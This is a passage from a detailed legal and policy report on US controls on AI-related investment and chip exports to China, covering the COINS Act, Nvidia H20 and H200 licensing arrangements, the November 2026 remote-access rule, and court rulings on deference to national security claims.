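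Treasury has not published a conclusion from its review, which Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the department "struggled" to justify. Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion, and on April 27, 2026, the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the sale on national security grounds, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reported that by October Manus was independent again and had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Both investment firms have long-standing ties to China.

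### The COINS Act

Congress wrote the program into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the defense authorization act that Trump signed on December 18, 2025. It added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela (while the Maduro government lasted) to the countries of concern, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). American sanctions already blocked most new investment in several of these countries, so China remains the country that matters for AI.

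The act also added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the list of sectors. Pillsbury describes both as new, although the 2024 rule already banned some investments in supercomputers in its semiconductor category. Treasury can add more technologies, but only after consulting congressional committees and taking public comment.

The law firm Covington (2025) saw a bipartisan wish to ground the restrictions in a statute "rather than in executive action alone". The original program would have ended if a president had revoked the order or let the emergency lapse. Treasury now has a legal duty to run the program, and it will no longer depend on IEEPA, which the Supreme Court read narrowly in its February 2026 ruling on tariffs. Congress added the new law to the DPA as Title VIII. The DPA's sunset clause names only Titles I, III and VII, so the investment program should survive even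 if Congress lets those titles expire on December 11.

Under the statute, Treasury still decides which AI systems to cover and can grant exemptions, so a later administration could shrink the program substantially without asking Congress. It could also stop enforcing the rule, as Commerce did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

Congress's formal oversight of the program is stronger. Treasury must report to Congress every year on how it runs and enforces the program, and Congress authorized $150 million for it in each of two fiscal years, according to Clifford Chance (2025). The president also gained the power to sanction the Chinese companies themselves. The public still sees very little of individual cases because Treasury keeps investors' notices confidential. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports a total of about 100 notices in the program's first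 21 months.

### Treasury's proposal of October 2026

That document, issued on October 22, is the draft rule for carrying out the COINS Act. Comments are due on December 7, 2026, and the act requires a final version by March 13, 2027. Until then the 2024 rule stays in force, so the program still relies on the emergency powers Biden invoked, a year after Congress replaced them.

Treasury wants to drop the compute thresholds and lists of uses for AI, and to ban investment in Chinese developers of any AI system (WilmerHale, *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments*, 2026). The draft calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but its definition also covers quite ordinary software. Rhodium Group attributes the change to how fast the technology is changing, which means no single benchmark can identify the advanced models. It reads the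 definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agents, robots and self-driving cars. Under the draft, the fund in the example above could not invest in the Shanghai company at all.

The wrapper argument would fail under this version of the rule, and Treasury has also tried to rule out the argument based on incorporation in the Cayman Islands. A company would count as Chinese if its main business activities were in China or if a Chinese person could direct its management, even by contract. The ban would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exclude stock purchases, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026).

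The ban may go further than Congress intended. Treasury says in its press release, *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), that the act lets it set "technical parameters" for banned and notifiable technologies. An investor could argue that a ban on every AI system sets no technical parameter and leaves no AI investments in the notifiable category. Treasury would probably reply that it gets to choose the parameters.

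### Objections to the program

Business groups expected investors to abandon lawful deals out of caution. The US Chamber of Commerce, commenting on the 2024 draft, called the program the first attempt by a Western democracy to control outgoing capital for security reasons, and said its success would depend on "crystal clear definitions". The fear is reasonable because the penalty can be twice the investment and investors are responsible for facts they failed to discover. Treasury has published answers to more than 50 common questions, and the COINS Act requires it to give investors confidential, non-binding feedback on planned deals. A ban on all investment in Chinese AI would remove the arguments about compute, but it would also block many harmless investments. The 100 notices do not show how many deals investors dropped.

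A second complaint is that investors judge their own cases. The advantage, according to Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound*, is that they avoid the long reviews common at CFIUS. A start-up's funding round can collapse while officials deliberate. But Benchmark had a financial interest in its lawyers' answer, and Treasury began asking questions only after rival investors had complained in public. A less famous fund might have attracted no attention. Semafor's reporter thought Benchmark's decision not to file suggested a problem with the process, and wanted some form of review fast enough for venture capital.

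Critics also doubt that American limits achieve much while investors from other countries can still buy in. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules, partly because American drug companies would otherwise lose access to Chinese research that European rivals could still buy. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to review outgoing investments in AI, chips and quantum technology, but did not ask them to block any. Even if all US allies cooperated, Chinese companies could still raise money at home, and Manus replaced Benchmark's $75 million several times over. The program's defenders can argue that American investors also provide intangible benefits, such as contacts in Silicon Valley, that a Chinese fund may not be able to match. That is plausible for a young company looking for its first foreign customers, but much less so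 for an established developer that mainly lacks advanced chips.

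## Chip licenses as bargaining tools and the control of remote computing, April 2025 to December 2026

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration blocked sales of a weak Nvidia chip to China, then allowed them in exchange for a share of the revenue. It later allowed sales of a much stronger chip, subject to a tariff, and finally restricted the rental of such chips in other countries. Congress passed no new export law during this period. BIS took all of these steps using its licensing power under ECRA.

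### The H20 letter and the 15% share

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just below the 2023 thresholds. On April 9, 2025, the government told the company that it now needed a license to send the chip to China, citing a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14, it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both notices in a securities filing. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory speed or connection speed, which closed the gap left by TPP, a measure that does not count memory speed. But because officials did this by private notice, other chip designers had no published limit to follow. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell.

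In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had promised it licenses after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 control a "negotiating chip". This use of a license may be lawful, since ECRA allows controls that serve foreign policy as well as national security, and American weapons makers need the magnets. But it makes the supercomputer explanation harder to believe, because the H20 had not changed in three months.

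In August it became public that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in China in exchange for export licenses. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected at least 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. Little money was at stake in the end, because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15% of that would be about $7.5 million.

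### The H200 and the 25% tariff

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the sales. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and more memory. Its TPP of about 15,800 is nearly seven times that of the H20, which the government had treated eight months earlier as too dangerous to sell.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. Chips qualified if their total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 met these limits, but its newer B200 did not.

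The text in the Federal Register attached several conditions. American customers must have enough supply, and production for China must not use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own users so that banned parties cannot reach the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave for China.

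The testing condition also made it possible to collect the money. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing before it can send them to China. In January, Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25% tariff on imports of such chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips bound for re-export.

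### Whether the government can charge for a license

Critics of the 15% share pointed to two prohibitions. ECRA bars any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)), and the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State".

The Supreme Court has applied the constitutional ban on export taxes strictly. It struck down a federal tax on insurance for exported goods in *United States v. IBM* (1996) and a harbor charge that exporters paid as a percentage of their cargo's value in *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998). The government had called the harbor charge a fee for using the ports, but the Court held that such a fee must fairly match the services the exporter receives. A percentage of revenue from chip sales is unrelated to BIS's cost of reviewing a license application. Because the ban binds Congress,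 a new statute could not authorize the charge on chip sales either.

The administration never published a full legal defense. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said in August 2025 that Commerce was still working out the legality and mechanics of the deal. The companies agreed to pay, so the government could argue that the payment was part of a contract and not a tax. This argument is not very convincing, because Nvidia could not legally sell the chip without the license and officials wanted the money in return for it. The government has a better answer to the objection under section 4815(c), which covers fees for handling an application. A share of later sales is arguably something else, though the section's phrase "in connection with" is broad.

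The tariff is easier to defend in court. The Constitution allows duties on imports, Congress gave the president power over them in section 232, and the Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 concerned a different law, IEEPA. A challenger would have to argue that the government makes Nvidia import the chips only so that it can tax them on their way to China. It would help the challenger that the tariff exempts most chips that stay in the country. It would also help that customs law normally refunds nearly all of the duty on goods that are exported again, so the tariff raises money from these sales only if exporters cannot claim the refund. A judge who went by the tariff's form would treat it as an ordinary import duty, but one who looked at its practical effect could well find that it is an export tax.

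Hardly anyone can challenge the payments in court, because the companies that pay also benefit from the licenses. If Nvidia sued, it would risk billions of dollars in sales and have to keep applying for licenses to the agency it had sued. ECRA also prevents it from challenging BIS's licensing decisions under the APA. Courts generally turn away taxpayers and individual members of Congress who object to how the executive raises money. A competitor would struggle to show that Nvidia's payments hurt it.

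The most plausible plaintiff is a company that has already paid and no longer wants the licenses. U.S. Shoe paid the harbor charge, then sued for a refund and won. Nvidia warned investors in 2025 that a revenue share could expose it to litigation, but no court appears to have ruled on either arrangement.

### Where H200 sales stand

The US government approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia AI chips, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Chinese government then became the main obstacle to deliveries. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that American officials had licensed more buyers by July but that deliveries were still negligible. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese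 import licenses. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. If customs officials valued them at the sale price, a 25% tariff would be $600 million. On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips are probably not held up for lack of an American license for the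 mainland.

Those 600,000 chips have about twelve times the computing power that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country like Switzerland over three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that H200 sales help China build better models by giving it high-end chips it could not otherwise get. The chips that arrived support that objection, but several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each by November. A license's bargaining value also depends on whether the other government wants the product, and China's leaders would rather their companies buy Chinese chips.

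### The November 2026 rule

BIS had worried since 2023 about Chinese companies renting restricted chips in other countries. It addressed this in November 2026 in the interim final rule that formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule.

Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The data center can be in any foreign country, and the companies can get access indirectly, for example through a reseller. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case.

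"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster explains that operators have to count "linked" data centers together, meaning sites that share work and data as one system. An H200 has about 15,800 TPP, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit, as do about 330 B200s. A developer that used 760 H200s at 40% of their full speed would need about four months to match the training compute of DeepSeek's V3 model, and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations in Biden's reporting order. The limit is therefore low enough to affect fairly modest projects, although a company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators.

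The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that picks videos or products for each user. ByteDance can apparently keep renting foreign servers to run TikTok's recommendations. An operator would have to make sure that a customer did not also train a chatbot on the same servers, which may be hard to see from outside.

BIS added a separate license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had drawn attention for reportedly making $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone on to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. A government that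 tolerates evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the five-country license as long as BIS receives monthly reports. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, this exception does not cap how many chips they can put in any one country. Suppose a Malaysian company and an American one each want to install 5,000 H200s in Malaysia. The Malaysian company's supplier needs a license, whoever the customers are, while the American company's supplier does not. The data center rule applies to either company if it plans to rent 1,000 of the chips, or about 15.8 million TPP, to a Chinese developer.

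### Controlling the chip instead of the access

BIS wrote the data center rule around chips because its old advisory opinions on cloud computing treated renting out computing capacity as outside the EAR, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Before November 2026, a Malaysian operator could therefore usually rent H100s to a Chinese company that it could not have shipped them to.

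On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or the cloud. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* links the vote to a gap many people saw in BIS's authority. ECRA gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers of items, and computing time is not clearly an item. Senators from both parties, including Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Ron Wyden, sponsored a companion bill, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. By mid-November, the Senate had not passed the measure.

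The November rule largely avoids the problem. Sending a chip from the United States to Malaysia is plainly an export, and BIS has always been able to restrict exports based on how the buyer will use them. Under the rule, BIS needs to show only that the supplier knew about the planned rental when it shipped the chip, not that the Chinese customer received anything.

The theory is weaker for chips that are already abroad. If a data center takes on a large Chinese customer a year after it bought its chips, the rule requires the operator to get a license then, even if it had no part in the original export. BIS can cite ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's "end-use" within a foreign country. The operator could reply that it still uses the chips to rent out computing power and that only the customer is new. BIS has the stronger argument if "end-use"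 means the work the chip does for the customer, but no court has decided whether it does.

Data centers that already served such customers when the rule took effect must get a license by about February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". That warning threatens their supply of new chips but does not mention a fine, possibly because BIS had told the industry for years that renting was lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims in the rule about the legal status of these older arrangements "significant but contestable".

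Chips that never leave the United States appear to fall outside the new control. When a Chinese developer rents 10,000 H200s in Virginia, no chips are exported, and the in-country transfers that BIS regulates take place in foreign countries. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap. Under Commerce's unfinished 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers, officials would at least have learned of such rentals.

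### Who wrote the rule, and what others thought of it

BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The arrangement is probably lawful, since ECRA gives the power to the president. But it makes the rule's origins harder to trace, because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the National Security Council, which a federal appeals court held in 1996 is not an agency.

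The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day BIS published it, and the public has until January 19, 2027, to comment. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on ECRA to issue the rule without prior comment. Secrecy had some value, since operators with advance notice could have rushed to import chips. That reason is weaker for data centers already serving Chinese customers, which BIS gave 90 days anyway.

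John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said the rule closed loopholes that China had exploited for years and that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to China. His statement does not quite contradict the H200 licenses, because the H200 is no longer among Nvidia's most advanced chips. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise considers remote access the easiest way around the limits on shipping chips.

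Industry opinion is more guarded. The chip analysts Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) published *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* four days before BIS released the rule, just after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. They support some restrictions but think badly designed ones harm American interests. They expected Congress to move faster with Huang, the most prominent opponent of chip controls, gone. They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If so, smuggling has supplied far more computing power than the licensed H200 sales, and limits on legal rentals could make smuggled chips more valuable.

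The immediate difficulty for data center operators is identifying their customers. They have to trace ownership through resellers and parent companies, and may have to separate Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on the 12 million threshold and the method for adding up linked sites, which operators must follow in the meantime.

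## What courts had decided about national security claims, 1952 to August 2026

Before 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a security measure aimed at an AI model. If a data center operator challenged the November rule in court, lawyers on both sides would have to argue from decisions about steel mills, wind farms, encryption programs, drones and tariffs.

### Presidential power and predictions of risk

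In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Defense Production Act (DPA) then allowed the government to requisition property, but the government told the Supreme Court that the Act's procedure was "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled against Truman 6 to 3. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that a president's power must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that commanding the armed forces did not entitle Truman to take over private factories at home.

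Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's wishes. Truman's power was at its weakest because Congress had rejected a general power of seizure when it rewrote labor law in 1947. A president who restricts exports under ECRA has Congress's authorization, so a challenger usually has to argue that the statute does not cover what the government did.

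The leading case for deference, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), concerned one worker's security clearance. Thomas Egan lost his job at a Navy submarine base in Washington State when the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the denial. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, and that the board lacked the expertise to make it.

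In *Egan* (1988), the Court decided only what the Merit Systems Protection Board could do under its statute, though government lawyers often cite the case as if it put security decisions beyond review. Justice Blackmun also wrote that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on executive authority in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Later that year, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though the law left dismissals to the agency director's discretion.

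In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court deferred to the president on a measure whose motive was openly disputed. President Trump had restricted entry from eight countries, most with Muslim majorities, after calling for a ban on Muslims during his campaign. The Court upheld the restrictions 5–4. Chief Justice John Roberts found that the immigration statute "exudes deference" to the president, and asked only whether the policy had a plausible connection to security. He concluded that it did, partly because agencies had reviewed how well each country shared information about travelers. But the restrictions applied to foreigners abroad, who have no constitutional right to enter the country, and Roberts tied his lenient test to that setting. An American company that claims the government punished it for its speech has a better argument for closer review.

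### Access to the unclassified evidence

Ralls, a Delaware company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four Oregon wind farm projects in March 2012 without first notifying CFIUS. The sites were in or near Navy training airspace. In September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects, and officials showed the company none of their evidence.

The D.C. Circuit (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* that the CFIUS statute barred courts from reviewing a president's decision but not the process leading up to it. Ralls had owned the wind farm projects under state law, so the Constitution entitled it to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before it lost them. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014) noted that no appeals court had previously required the government to disclose evidence from a CFIUS review.

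The ruling did not return the wind farms to Ralls. Obama could have read the company's response and issued the same order, and no judge could then have reviewed that order. The parties settled in 2015.

### Source code as speech

In the 1990s the government required an export license for strong encryption software, even if the author only wanted to post the source code online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued over the rules in 1995, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him, 2 to 1. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, so the license requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that lets officials stop speech before anyone hears it. Courts allow prior restraints only with strict safeguards, and the export rules set almost no limits on officials' discretion, no firm deadline for decisions, and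 no prompt review by a court.

The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding, but only in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code for a course. The Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech, but because code also makes a computer do things, it chose a more lenient test, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves an important interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the revised rules passed.

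Neither case concerned model weights, and the analogy is imperfect because a programmer can read source code and learn from it, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. A developer could reply that people also publish weights to share research. If a court treated weights as speech, ECRA's exemption from APA review would be a problem for BIS, because the *Bernstein* panel objected to the same lack of judicial oversight.

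### The Pentagon's lists of Chinese companies

In 1998 Congress told the Defense Department to list companies tied to the Chinese military, but the department published no list until 2020. That November Trump used IEEPA to ban Americans from buying listed companies' shares. The department added the smartphone maker Xiaomi to the list on January 14, 2021, and by mid-February the company had lost about $10 billion in market value.

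The Pentagon's explanation was a two-page memo that misquoted the statute and relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. The company was investing in AI and 5G, and its chief executive had received a state award for entrepreneurs, whose earlier winners included the maker of a popular chili sauce.

In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the Pentagon's listing of Xiaomi. The Pentagon argued that Xiaomi was "affiliated" with the Chinese military because they had a common purpose. Contreras held that the word required control or common ownership, as the Pentagon's own regulations defined it. He also found the evidence inadequate even under a deferential standard, since every large phone maker was investing in AI and 5G. The government's lawyers conceded that they could not identify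 any technology Xiaomi had transferred to the Chinese state. The Pentagon agreed in May to remove Xiaomi from the list, JD Supra reported.

Congress had meanwhile written a broader law, section 1260H of the 2021 defense authorization act. Under it, a company can qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor" if it has facilities in certain Chinese industrial zones and contributes to China's defense industry. The Pentagon used this law to list Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars, and the drone maker DJI.

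Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld both listings in 2025. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense*, he called the standard of review "extremely deferential". The Pentagon had relied mainly on one article from the website Defense One to find that Hesai contributed to China's defense industry, and Friedman accepted the article along with some supporting evidence about state research projects. But he did not defer to the Pentagon on what the law meant. The Pentagon argued that any product with both civilian and military uses was enough. Friedman pointed out that this could include almost anything, and required a "substantial" military application.

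Much of the difference in outcomes therefore comes from the statutes. Xiaomi's listing required a relationship that did not exist, while Hesai did have facilities in the zones. The Pentagon had also begun to write longer explanations. Even so, a finding that rests mainly on a news article does not seem to reflect much military expertise.

In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia deferred further to the government. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defense industry. Judge Friedman still upheld the finding, relying on other parts of the record without reading the classified version. The law firm White & Case told clients that they would need the right facts and early preparation to overcome such deference.

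On appeal, the D.C. Circuit overturned parts of this reasoning in August 2026, in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*. Judge Bradley Garcia let the Pentagon infer from an article about Chinese subsidies that DJI was receiving them. But he held that a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave, and nobody outside the government knew the Pentagon's reasons. Friedman may now read the classified version and decide again.

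Four days later, Garcia wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). It held that the Constitution entitles a company to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before it is listed, because a listing damages its reputation and disqualifies it from some federal contracts. The Pentagon argued that a warning would help companies hide their ties to the Chinese government. Garcia required a specific reason to think Hesai would do this, as a publicly traded company that had already been on the list. DJI lost its due process claim because it had argued only that the listing shut it out of its business, and it still dominated the world drone market.

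Hesai and DJI both remain on the list for now. Hesai's lawyer said in *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026) that the ruling could affect similar government lists. Judges can still reject the Pentagon's factual claims. On August 7, another Washington judge blocked the listing of the drug services company WuXi AppTec after finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

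### TikTok before and after Congress acted

In August 2020, Trump used IEEPA to ban dealings with ByteDance. He separately issued a CFIUS order that the company sell TikTok's American assets. Under the IEEPA order, Commerce told app stores to stop offering TikTok and internet companies to stop hosting it. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the download ban hours before it was due to take effect, and blocked the remaining restrictions in December. In Philadelphia, Judge Wendy Beetlestone ruled for three people who made their living from TikTok videos.

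Both judges relied on IEEPA's exemption for "information or informational materials", which Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not videos, but the judges answered that the exemption also forbids indirect regulation, and that the ban would stop Americans from exchanging videos with people abroad. Neither judge had to decide whether TikTok was dangerous. An AI developer could make the same argument against an IEEPA order that stopped a chatbot from answering foreign users.

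In 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. Congress can override its earlier laws, so IEEPA's exemption no longer mattered and TikTok could rely only on the Constitution. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The justices assumed that it restricted speech but found that its main aim, keeping China from collecting data on 170 million American users, was unrelated to the content of speech. They deferred to the government's prediction that China might exploit the data, though there was little public evidence that it had. They did not use the government's classified filings, and Justice Neil Gorsuch approved of that choice in a separate opinion.

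### What a statute authorizes

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), owners of herring boats challenged a rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on board. Lower courts had deferred to the fisheries agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that required such deference, and told judges to find a statute's best meaning themselves.

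The ruling has a limited effect on security law. Roberts wrote that Congress can still give an agency discretion with words such as "appropriate", and judges then check only that the agency stays within that grant. Section 4555 of the DPA, which uses the words "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", is a clear example. The government could also argue that BIS still deserves deference on what ECRA means, because the ruling relied on the part of the APA from which Congress exempted ECRA. That argument is not very strong, because Roberts also traced judges' duty to interpret statutes themselves to the Constitution.

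The most important recent ruling on emergency powers is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits, then used IEEPA to impose tariffs on nearly every country. The combined rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Two small businesses brought one case, and five other small businesses and 12 states brought a second.

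The Court held, by 6 votes to 3, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The statute lets a president "regulate" importation, but Roberts found no other law in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. None of the eight other verbs in the list involves raising money, and no president had used the statute for tariffs in almost 50 years. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

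The majority split over the major questions doctrine, which Mehra had raised against Biden's reporting order. The doctrine requires the executive to show clear authorization from Congress for far-reaching powers. The Court had used this reasoning to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate for 84 million workers. Roberts applied the doctrine to the tariffs and rejected exceptions for emergencies and foreign affairs, but only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that the doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs.

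The Court therefore has no majority for using the doctrine against a security statute. Even Roberts's argument depended heavily on the Constitution giving Congress the taxing power, and he left open how the doctrine applies to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". A company that challenged an export control on an AI model could point out that BIS was using an old power in a new way. But ECRA plainly authorizes export controls, so the company would do better to argue that the activity is not an export. Under the ruling, a president can also still use IEEPA to block or prohibit foreign transactions.

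### Where judges defer

Judges deferred most when the government predicted a danger. *Egan*, *Trump v. Hawaii* and *TikTok v. Garland* all depended on what someone might do later, which a court can rarely check. A judge who wrongly blocks a security measure may also cause irreversible harm. But judges routinely interpret statutes and decide whether a company had a fair hearing, usually without having to assess how serious the danger is. This is why Friedman could reject the Pentagon's definition of a military contributor and still accept its judgment about laser sensors.

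Judges have also deferred less to the government when plaintiffs claimed retaliation. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend security clearances at several law firms that had represented his opponents or hired people he disliked, and to restrict the firms' access to federal buildings. The government cited *Egan*, but four federal judges in Washington ruled for Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey, finding that the orders punished the firms for protected speech and advocacy. The government appealed.

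To decide a retaliation claim, a court must determine why officials acted, and their own statements are often good evidence. But under the usual test, the government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing for a legitimate reason. If that reason is a security risk, the judge again has to evaluate a prediction of harm. Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits against the Pentagon raised this problem.

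The pattern does not hold in every case. Contreras also rejected the Pentagon's conclusion about Xiaomi on the facts, because the evidence was so poor. A company that wins on process may gain little, since officials can then hold the hearing and reach the same result.

### Whether officials earn the deference

Legal scholars disagree about whether judges should defer this much. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defended broad deference in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argued that in an emergency the executive has better information and can act quickly and in secret, while judges cannot reliably tell a necessary measure from an excessive one. On this view, deferring judges will sometimes uphold a bad policy, but they would do more damage by trying to correct the executive.

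In *A Hard Look or a Blind Eye* (2005), Jonathan Masur objected that courts often accept the military's factual claims without asking whether anyone applied expertise to them. He wanted judges to review such claims much as they review other agencies' findings. In *National Security Fact Deference* (2009), Robert Chesney proposed that judges ask in each case whether officials really had better information or more expertise than the court.

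Two Supreme Court cases give the critics some support. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Court accepted the military's reasons for removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The Justice Department admitted in 2011 that its lawyers had withheld a naval intelligence report that contradicted those reasons. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Court let the Air Force withhold an accident report from the widows of men killed in a bomber crash. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little that looked like a military secret.

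The Xiaomi memo is a more recent example. If Contreras had trusted the Pentagon, Americans would have had to sell their Xiaomi shares because of two facts from an annual report. The government told him it did not plan to rely on other evidence. Posner and Vermeule could answer that a few bad cases do not show how often officials are right, and that the best evidence may be classified. But a judge can read classified evidence in private, so secrecy alone is a poor reason for a court not to examine the evidence.

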